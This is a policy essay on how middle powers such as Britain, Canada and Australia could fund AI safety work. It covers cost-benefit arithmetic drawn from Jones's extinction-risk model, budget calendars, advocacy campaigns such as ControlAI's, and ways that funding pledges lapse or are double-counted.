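
Cost is another obstacle. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and admits that the most plausible European and national instruments could supply only tens of billions. Even with enough money, the club would depend on American hardware. Noetra, the Japanese robotics project that Brookings would build on, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which leaves it exposed to US export rules. Washington might also object to the club. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters, telling countries in an American-led supply-chain initiative that they can't also join "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

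Very large targets can also become an excuse for inaction. In *The Future's Not Set*, a reply to Leicht's $500 billion proposal, guywj calls the proposal the best writing on the subject but warns that it could turn into a case for doing nothing. If every smaller effort is self-deception and the full one is politically impossible, a treasury can agree with the whole analysis and still spend nothing.

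### Lead on security and coordination

In an October 2026 commentary, Chatham House suggests a cheaper role for Britain, which could drive coordination among middle powers and specialise in AI security. It calls the Finnish-Norwegian text "just a call to action" but also a possible sign that middle powers are building the means to coordinate. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, committed British leadership to a global agreement on AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly, although his government hadn't signed the Finnish-Norwegian text. Ministers are also considering a legal duty to report serious AI incidents.

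This suits a country that already has the best-funded institute and will chair the G20 in 2027. The budget already covers most of the cost, and the rest is largely diplomats' time.

The objection is that such leadership depends on foreign models. Reuters noted in April that five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. If Washington withholds a new model from British testers, Britain has less to tell its partners. Coordination also tends to produce more meetings than results, and ministers can present the meetings as leadership. Sovereign AI strategies compete for the same money, and Chatham House's research paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (February 2026) makes the case for them.

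Only a few countries can lead in this way. Norway or Canada could realistically become very good at one kind of test and trade the results for results from other kinds. Norway could examine what AI agents can do to power stations and offshore platforms, which it would want to know anyway.

Forethought, a research organisation, adds a reason for testing that doesn't depend on the risk of human extinction. It advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can, and to use it to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to help the United States or China disempower them. If Washington agreed to build such a refusal into its models, Japan would still need people who could check that it was there and hadn't been removed in the next version. They would need the same skills as AISI's testers, and a defence ministry could justify paying for them.

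### Does it pay for one country alone?

A rough formula can test the claim that AI safety is in a country's own interest. Spending an amount C pays for one country, even if it ignores everybody else, when

**cut in risk × population × value of a statistical life > C**

The cut in risk is the fall in the probability of a catastrophe that kills the whole population. The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay C$80 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, they would together pay C$8 million to prevent one expected death. The Government of Canada's *Policy on Cost-Benefit Analysis* requires departments to use a set value when they assess regulations. The Australian Office of Impact Analysis' *Value of statistical life* (2026) recommends A$5.9 million in 2025 dollars.

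*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Canada*, a review of existing estimates, arrives at C$13 million in 2020 dollars and describes this as 43% above the official Canadian figure, which must therefore be about C$9.1 million. For a programme that costs 100 million in local currency, the break-even points are:

| Country | Value per life | Population | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, round figure | C$8m | 40 million | 3.1 in 10 million |
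| Canada, implied official value | C$9.1m | 40 million | 2.7 in 10 million |
| Canada, updated estimate | C$13m | 40 million | 1.9 in 10 million |
| Australia, official value | A$5.9m | 28 million | 6.1 in 10 million |

A cut of 3 in 10 million would lower a 1% risk to 0.99997%. Equivalently, spending C$100 million breaks even at the implied official value of a life if it saves 11 Canadian lives on average, which seems like an easy test to pass.

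#### Jones's results

The formula follows *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts consider the risk from AI at least as large, so he asks how much spending to reduce it a similar calculation would justify.

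His model has a single planner who chooses how much of the nation's income to spend on safety. In the baseline case, there is a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Safety spending can cut this risk by at most half, and spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter. The planner values each life at $10 million and gives no weight to people not yet born.

The optimal spending in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year, or 8.3% if the risk is halved. Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. The planner should spend at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and nothing in 33.1%. Spending nothing is best when money does little to reduce the risk or when the risk is very low, for example if the baseline risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

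Growiec and Prettner (2025) report a similarly large number in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Even at about the lowest risk that any AI expert gives, the planner in their model would pay at least 10% of consumption each year for complete safety, which no real programme can offer.

Jones's baseline figure also has a problem that a treasury economist may notice. In the March 2025 version, he values removing all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk. Jones seems to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. If the planner counts all ten years' costs, the baseline assumptions no longer justify any spending, because even the first dollar returns only about 42 cents. Advocates can borrow Jones's method, but they should be wary of quoting his percentages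 to a finance ministry.

#### Canada alone, ten countries or the whole world

Jones's assumption about effectiveness can be applied to a small programme. If a year of American GDP removes half of the removable risk, C$100 million lowers the risk by about 1 in 115 million. That is roughly a thirtieth of what Canada needs to break even. The value of that cut depends on whose lives the calculation includes:

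| Whose lives count | Benefit if the risk is 1% | Benefit if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Canada (40 million people) | C$3m | C$16m |
| The ten countries (540 million) | C$42m | C$210m |
| The world (8.2 billion) | C$650m | C$3.2bn |

All the amounts value a life at C$9.1 million, which is more than poorer countries would use for themselves. The 5% column reflects a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but the questions were not limited to the next decade.

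On these assumptions, the programme is a bad purchase for Canada alone but an excellent one for the world. At a risk of 5%, it is also worthwhile for ten countries that share the cost. This is the free-rider problem again, and it suggests that advocates should have evidence before claiming that the programme would pay off for their country even if nobody else contributed, whereas it is easier to defend the claim that it would pay off if others joined.

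#### What the formula can't do

The table depends almost entirely on Jones's assumption about effectiveness, a number he chose for illustration and that applies to a country spending trillions. The first C$100 million in a small field could do far more good per dollar, and if it did more than about 30 times as much, Canada would gain even on its own. The money could also achieve nothing, or even do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an online post about Jones's paper, observed that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of having made it worse.

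Nobody can settle this by measurement, because a fall of 3 in 10 million in the chance of an event that has never happened would not show up in any data. A transport department with a plan to save 11 lives at railway crossings can point to past accidents and to crossings it has already rebuilt, but an AI ministry that claims it will save 11 lives has no comparable evidence.

The break-even threshold is also so low that too many competing proposals can meet it. Research on asteroids, engineered viruses or nuclear accidents could break even on the same claim of 3 in 10 million. If twenty such proposals arrive in one year, all of them pass, and the minister can't use the formula to rank them.

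The argument is firmer for smaller disasters. A C$100 million programme would also break even if it lowered the chance of a C$10 billion cyberattack by one percentage point. That number is uncertain too, but insurers and security agencies routinely estimate such losses, and a finance ministry can question their assumptions. The formula also omits the private benefits to Canada of having an institute, which may be worth more than the country's tiny share of a global benefit.

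### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about whether middle powers can affect what frontier developers do. Leicht says they can't from their present position, but might if they became much stronger. ControlAI and Conjecture think they can if enough of them threaten serious economic harm. Both sides are talking about coercion, and on that question Leicht has the stronger argument, because no coalition has come close to exerting the pressure that ControlAI and Conjecture's plan requires.

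Research funding works differently, because a company can choose to adopt a published method that it finds useful. OpenAI paid £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, which suggests that it expected to gain from the results, even if part of the gain was good publicity. AISI's voluntary tests also give a middle power a chance to report a fault while the developer can still fix it. This influence is modest, but it costs tens of millions of pounds and doesn't require a trade war.

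The sides also disagree about how far domestic spending helps people abroad. Leicht expects defensive projects to have "positive spillover effects", and some clearly would, such as Britain's planned centre for finding software vulnerabilities. If the centre reports a flaw in a widely used program, the repair protects a clinic in Nairobi as well as one in Leeds. If the security services keep the flaw secret for their own use, nobody else benefits. Other domestic spending, such as retraining British office workers, may be excellent policy but does not help people in other countries.

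Domestic defence can't replace work on the models themselves if the worst danger is that a developer loses control of one. Patched hospital computers and a stock of vaccines would help against criminals who use AI, but much less against a system that its developer could no longer stop. Anyone who considers that outcome likely will find Leicht's programme worthwhile but think it does little about the main danger.

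Events since January have weakened part of Leicht's premise. In an earlier essay, *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht wrote that middle powers underestimated the pace of AI, and Leicht doubted that any single shock would change this. The Medicare breach and the website closures in October look like such shocks, and leaders now discuss frontier AI at the United Nations. Britain has also funded AISI, and Canada and Germany have funded LawZero.

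Ministers, however, defended that spending mostly on grounds of security, sovereignty and jobs, which supports Leicht's advice on how to talk to governments. That advice has so far held up better than his claim about what they can afford. The call from Finland and Norway, which comes closest to a global mission, still has no budget. Governments will evidently pay for work with global benefits when they can describe it as a national project.

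Following that advice is risky. A minister who pays for a laboratory for the sake of sovereignty may later expect it to keep its discoveries at home, and an advocate who used that argument will find it awkward to object. Advocates can reduce this risk by leading with the national benefit and writing the international one into the agreement.

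## Getting the money into a budget and keeping it there

On 31 July 2026 the British chancellor set an October date for his Budget (Civil Service World, *Healey sets October date for Autumn Budget*, 2026). The Treasury stopped taking outside requests on 9 September (Ross Martin, *Autumn Budget 2026 representations invited*). Anyone who started when the date was announced had 40 days to find a sponsor, price a programme and submit it.

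Few people can do all that in 40 days, so advocates have to do most of the work earlier. They first find the department that would own the money, then submit a costed request in time, win over a minister and the finance ministry, and gather support in other parties. Finally, they get the money into a budget line that runs for several years.

### Finding the department

In Britain the owner is the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which is replacing DSIT. In Canada it is ISED, and in Australia it is the industry department. At the European Commission it is the directorate for digital policy, which includes the AI Office.

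An advocate can quickly find out who is responsible for AI safety by checking who answers questions about it in parliament. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), for example, gives Evan Solomon, the AI minister, a prepared answer on why the government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It says that safety is critical to public trust in AI. An advocate who gives the same reason leaves officials with less to draft.

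In Britain, the foreign ministry would be a poor choice to run an international programme, even though it seems the natural one. After the 2025 Spending Review, LabourList (2025) reported that the Foreign Office's day-to-day budget would fall from £8.4 billion to £7.1 billion at that year's prices by the end of the parliament. A new £3 million programme there would have to displace something that had already survived a round of cuts.

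### Four calendars

| Government | When to ask | When it decides | Next large opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Late summer, through the Treasury's online portal | Autumn Budget | Spending review in 2027 |
| Canada | Summer, to the Commons finance committee and the finance department | Budget in early November, update in spring | Spring update in 2027 |
| Australia | Usually by the end of January, to the Treasury | Budget in May, mid-year update in December | Submissions for the May 2027 budget |
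| European Union | While governments negotiate the 2028-2034 budget, then each spring | Once for seven years, then every December | Programme rules and first work programmes for 2028 |

**Britain** sets budgets through spending reviews and a yearly Budget, which can add money for something urgent or politically important between reviews. Miller explains in *Institutionalization of the spending review process* that since 2024 the government has had to hold a review every two years and set budgets for at least three years. Ministers first agree their political priorities, then the Treasury asks departments for bids. The chancellor, John Healey, has said that his 10 Year Plan will frame the 2027 review, so a programme that fits nothing in that plan will start at a disadvantage.

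A Treasury minister has warned that some departments face real-terms cuts at the spending review, PoliticsHome reported the day after the Budget (*Treasury Minister Warns Some Departments Face Real-Terms Cuts At Spending Review*, 2026). According to London Loves Business' *UK spending cuts loom as Chancellor signals ‘hard decisions’ to fund defence*, the head of Britain's fiscal watchdog said departments outside defence, health and education could face real-terms cuts of around 2.6% over the last three years of the forecast.

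A programme that loses out in a spending review can still get money later. The Institute for Fiscal Studies noted in *Spending Review 2025* that governments nearly always reopen these settlements, and almost always to increase them. AISI received an extra £120 million in this way in October 2026, sixteen months after the review that had fixed its budget.

**Canada** now presents its main budget in the autumn. The House of Commons finance committee collects written briefs beforehand and received 948 in 2025, many of them about AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Ottawa gets nearly 1,000 federal budget briefs* (2025). At 15 minutes each, one person would need about six working weeks to read all 948. A brief is therefore mainly useful as a document that a friendly MP or official can cite later. Another opening is a Senate committee's study of AI, which covers safety. The Senate of Canada set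 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the final report, early enough for its recommendations to feed into the spring update.

**Australia** takes pre-budget submissions over its summer, and Senator David Pocock addressed his to the Assistant Treasurer (Pocock, *2026 Pre-Budget Submission*). The mid-year update in December offers a second chance at funding, and the AI Safety Institute got its money there. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, announced the institute in November 2025 but would not say what its budget was. He said such figures were best left to the Treasurer and the Finance Minister, according to a transcript from his office.

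**The European Union** agrees its budget for seven years at a time. In July 2025, the Commission proposed almost €2 trillion for 2028-2034. National governments must approve the plan unanimously, and the European Parliament must consent. Leaders were aiming for a deal by the end of 2026, which leaves little time to change the totals. The rules for individual programmes are a more realistic target, especially those for the research programme Horizon Europe and the proposed European Competitiveness Fund. The next opportunity is the work programmes, in which the Commission decides what to invite proposals for.

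Members of the European Parliament can also use the EU's yearly budget to propose pilot projects, which run for up to two years and need no new law. A pilot that helps safety institutes outside the largest member states compare test results would suit this procedure, although someone would then have to find permanent funding for it.

### A request that officials can use

According to Ross Martin's notice, the British Treasury wants to know the reason for a policy, its costs and benefits, and whether the government could deliver it. AI safety proposals are often weakest on delivery because the people they need are scarce.

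Suppose an advocate wants Britain to fund more research abroad. Based on average costs from AISI's existing work, the advocate could request five grants a year at £450,000 each, and five staff at £150,000 each to run them and work with partner institutes. That comes to £3 million a year, or £12 million over four years. The request should name the team that would do the work, say how long hiring would take, and describe what the department could show after twelve months.

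The proposal should also include a smaller version, because officials who like a proposal often have to shrink it and may otherwise cut the staff, leaving nobody to supervise the grants. Keeping all five staff but only two grants would cost £1.65 million a year.

Giving a wide price range is riskier. In January 2025 the Australian charity Good Ancestors asked for a safety institute costing between A$8 million and A$50 million a year. The government later provided about A$7.5 million a year on average, just below the bottom of the range. It might have chosen that figure anyway, but the request gave it no reason to think that A$8 million was too little.

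### Ministers, treasuries and other parties

In Britain, Canada and Australia, only the government can propose new spending, so backbench support affects a budget only if it persuades a minister. British MPs can send the Treasury requests through the same portal as everyone else, or by writing or talking to ministers, according to HM Treasury's *Budget November 2025* (2026), a reply to a parliamentary question.

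The department's minister has to rank the programme above others in the department's bid. The finance ministry then asks whether it could wait, whether somebody else could pay and whether the cost will grow. Britain's Treasury had a little room to approve new programmes in 2026. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) shows the government meeting its rule on day-to-day spending with £15 billion to spare in 2029-30. A £3 million programme would use 0.02% of that, but every other bidder can make the same argument.

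Support from other parties matters most after an election, because a new government can easily cut a programme that only one other party has defended. AISI's existing plan, for example, runs until March 2030, but Britain must hold a general election by August 2029. Advocates can reduce the risk of cuts by briefing opposition spokespeople while the funding request is still pending, and by asking a cross-party committee to follow the programme.

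A multi-year budget line means a programme doesn't have to defend its existence every autumn, but it does not bind later budgets. In June 2025 the UK government planned to spend 2.6% of GDP on defence from 2027 and treated 3% as an ambition for the next parliament. By October 2026 Healey had committed to 3% by 2030. LBC reported in *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts* that departments must cut their capital budgets by 1% between 2027-28 and 2029-30 to help cover a shortfall in the defence plan. Britain counts research as capital, so AISI's budget could lose about £600,000 a year if its department spreads the cut evenly.

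### What advocates asked for and what governments funded

| Who asked | Request | What the government funded |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ancestors, January 2025 | A$8m to A$50m a year for an Australian institute | Just under A$30m over four years, in December 2025 |
| Kate Chaney, before the May 2026 budget | Up to A$100m a year for the same institute | No visible increase by June 2026 |
| techUK, September 2026 | More money for AISI | £120m, in October 2026 |
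| Four Canadian AI research bodies, July 2025 | C$434m for recruiting researchers and commercialising their work | About 70 research chairs without a separate price, and C$130m for commercialisation, in June 2026 |
| ControlAI, from late 2024 | Binding regulation in Britain | Not a request for money |

ControlAI has run the largest documented campaign among legislators. By 5 May 2026 it had the signatures of 125 British parliamentarians, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI relied almost entirely on approaching people it didn't know. The signatories included about 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons, which is a lot for a small organisation but far too few to worry government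 whips.

In its own account, *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group says that it had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026 and that its briefings in Canada and Germany had grown from about 50 to over 100 in two months. It also credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian parliament. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that by July the British campaign was led by Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords.

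The supporters listed beside ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* include Conservative, Labour and Plaid Cymru politicians, so the campaign has the cross-party support that a funding request needs. But the statement calls for regulation of the most powerful AI systems, and its Canadian counterpart calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. Both policies would eventually cost money, but a finance ministry can't put either statement into a budget. An advocate who wants funding could give the same legislators a figure and ask them to raise it with the minister.

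**AI Governance and Safety Canada**, a non-profit, has also worked mainly through parliament. Its founder, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, told a committee that the group had made recommendations to the federal government since 2022, including a submission on a proposed AI law (Parliament of Canada). The group competes for attention with organisations that want much larger sums. Three of Canada's AI research institutes and the research non-profit CIFAR asked Solomon for C$434 million (Hemmadi, 2026), nearly nine times the safety institute's original C$50 million.

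Requests for funding for Australia's AI Safety Institute grew after it got its first money. In Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, the independent MP Kate Chaney described up to A$100 million a year as "a rounding error" in a A$735 billion budget. But the largest AI item in the May budget was a A$70 million programme called the AI Accelerator (Dudley-Nicholson, 2026). A month later, AAP still reported the institute's funding as A$29.9 million over four years.

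#### Who deserves the credit?

It is hard to tell whether diplomacy or domestic advocacy led to the Australian institute. Ayres announced it as a commitment that Australia had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025) presented it as a response to calls from the country's AI safety community since 2023. Both may be true, because the Seoul commitment gave advocates a promise to hold the government to, and Good Ancestors had cited it in its submission.

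Some requests arrive after the government has already decided to fund what they ask for. In February 2026, the Actuaries Institute asked the government to implement its plan for an AI Safety Institute, as AdviserVoice's *Climate adaptation, AI safety and health reform critical for Budget* (2026) reported. Ministers had already funded the institute two months earlier, so a tally of successful submissions could easily count this one by mistake.

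In Britain, outsiders can't see every budget request. The Treasury "does not publish individual representations", according to HM Treasury's *Budget November 2025* (2025), so the public record contains only those that the submitters release. techUK released its list and called the AISI money "a welcome win". It also asked for fiscal support to help small firms adopt AI and an investment credit for open-source AI, and got neither. The AISI money is weak evidence that techUK's submission influenced the Treasury, because an organisation that asks for many things will get some of them anyway.

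Better evidence would be a budget detail found in only one submission, such as an unusual sum or a named programme. A dated departmental bid quoting that submission would be stronger still. An advocate can request such a bid under freedom-of-information law, though officials often withhold policy advice.

### Who pays the advocates

Private donors pay for much of this work. In September 2026, Astralis Foundation ran a call for proposals with Macroscopic Ventures, open to researchers, writers, "builders and conveners". It had a budget of about $10 million. Applications closed on 23 October, with final decisions due by about 18 December. That is too late for the British and Canadian autumn budgets, but in time for Australian submissions in January and the British spending review.

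The sum is about twice what the Australian government spends on its safety institute in an average year. Critics can reasonably worry that a few donors who share a view of AI will decide which experts a small ministry hears from. If five organisations recommend the same programme, an official may take this for a consensus without knowing that one foundation funds all five.

Leicht, writing from inside the field, similarly complains that some groups have moved towards work on national sovereignty but "operate quietly and dodge affiliation" because the safety movement has a bad reputation with governments. He also warns that quick changes of position have made the movement look two-faced. He recommends that major funders openly support work on national interests and invite proposals for it.

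Astralis Foundation did much of this. Its call names the funders, the two people who drafted it and six advisers, including Leicht. The call's headings include building leverage over AI development and using it to make AI safer. Leicht had called that approach unrealistic in January, so the money may support both sides of the argument. Having him as an adviser makes the call more open to differing views, but it also means that one of the movement's sharper critics now advises its donors.

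The usual defence of privately funded advocacy is that everyone else lobbies too. techUK, for example, represents companies that sell to the government, and it wants a dedicated budget line for the AI assurance plan that it is a named partner in delivering. Almost nobody has a commercial reason to lobby for a public good, so without donors ministers would hear mostly from groups with commercial interests. This justifies allowing privately funded advocacy, but not hiding who pays for it. Lobbying rules don't always require disclosure. Canada requires organisations that lobby regularly to register, but the British and Australian registers cover only lobbyists for hire. A group that wants officials to trust it should name its funders on the first page of its submission.

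It is harder to tell whether donors get value for their money. The £120 million for AISI is worth about $161 million, so a $10 million campaign would break even on average if it raised the chance of such a package by about six percentage points. Nobody could detect a change of that size, because the requests are hidden and several causes affect the outcome.

### What goes wrong after the announcement

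#### The money runs out

Australia's main programme for national research infrastructure faces a "funding cliff" in 2028, with no certain funding afterwards, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*. The warning sign of such a cliff is an official funding table that ends, or drops to zero, while the organisation still has staff and contracts. People start to leave well before the money runs out, because a specialist with a year of funding left will look for another job.

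Britain did not publish the period its £120 million covers. After each Budget, the House of Commons Treasury Committee holds an inquiry and the government responds to its report, according to MercoPress' *Next Wednesday, Chancellor Healey delivers the Budget statement, PM Burnham’s first* (2026). An advocate could ask the committee to find out how many years the money has to last.

#### The same money appears twice

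The £120 million appeared in a Treasury press release and again in the Budget four days later, so the repetition is easy to spot. Canada's case is harder. The April 2024 budget gave C$50 million to create the safety institute, according to The Logic, and the June 2026 strategy promised C$50 million to expand it. The word "expand" implies new money, but because the amounts are identical, an analyst should check that ISED's spending plans rise by the full C$50 million. If they don't, the government has announced the same money twice.

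#### The money arrives slowly, or the posts stay empty

Canada's 2024 budget also promised up to C$300 million to help companies pay for computing. Two years later, on 12 May 2026, the government announced where the first C$66 million (22%) would go, according to its *Question Period Note*. The safety institute was quicker, opening seven months after the budget that funded it.

Hiring causes similar delays. In June 2026 Ayres told a Senate committee that Australia's institute was still recruiting, seven months after he had announced it. If ten posts at A$250,000 a year stay empty for six months, an institute underspends by A$1.25 million. That would have been more than a third of the Australian institute's first-year budget, and a finance ministry may conclude that the institute never needed the money. Australian senators question officials at these hearings several times a year, so they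 are a good place to ask how many posts are filled. Pocock used one to ask why the government had appointed a senior manager to the institute without a public announcement.

#### The purpose changes

When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Many people took the new name as a retreat from safety, but Greg Sadler, who heads Good Ancestors, wrote in *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* that the priorities had not changed significantly and that the institute still studied the potential loss of control of advanced AI systems. He was urging his own government to copy the institute, so he had a reason to describe it favourably.

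The institute's later work supports what he said about control research. Five months after the name change, it launched the Alignment Project, which funds such research. The change mattered more to people who had wanted the institute to study discrimination by AI systems. An institute's publications and grants are much better evidence of how it spends its money than a new name is.

Australia's institute may change more, even if it keeps its name. In June, Ayres said it would advise and not regulate. Under the plan of 10 November, it will supply technical expertise for a new regulator, according to Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026). The regulator will follow the model of Australia's existing online safety agency, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Australia thành lập cơ quan quản lý an toàn AI*. Supporting the regulator is useful, but unless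 the institute's budget grows, specialists who check companies' compliance with Australian rules will have less time for joint tests with other countries.

#### A new government cancels it

In August 2024, a month after winning the British election, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that the Conservatives had announced. The projects were an £800 million supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million of computing for AI research. Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without putting it in a budget. The university had already spent £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

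Much of the money came back. In January 2025 the government promised to increase its computing for AI research twentyfold by 2030, and in June the Spending Review provided up to £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer. The project had lost £50 million and about ten months, but its funding was now part of a departmental settlement. At the time of the election, the supercomputer was mainly an announcement and an empty building, unlike AISI, which survived. An advocate should therefore try to get a programme into the department's accounts, with people on the payroll, before the next election.

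### Was the pledge kept?

Two years after an announcement, the accounts for at least one full year should be available. These checks take an analyst a few days:

1. **Spending.** Find what the department spent, not what it planned, and divide it by what it had promised for the same years.
2. **New money.** Apply the five counting questions to the original announcement, and check whether the department cut a similar programme to pay for it.
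3. **People.** Compare the number of filled posts with the number planned. A parliamentary question will usually produce both.
4. **Purpose.** Read the list of grants and publications against the purpose stated on the day of the announcement.
5. **Use abroad.** Ask two or three foreign partners what they received and whether they used it.
6. **The year after.** Look for money in the first year beyond the pledge. If there is none, find out who will decide on renewal and when their budget closes.
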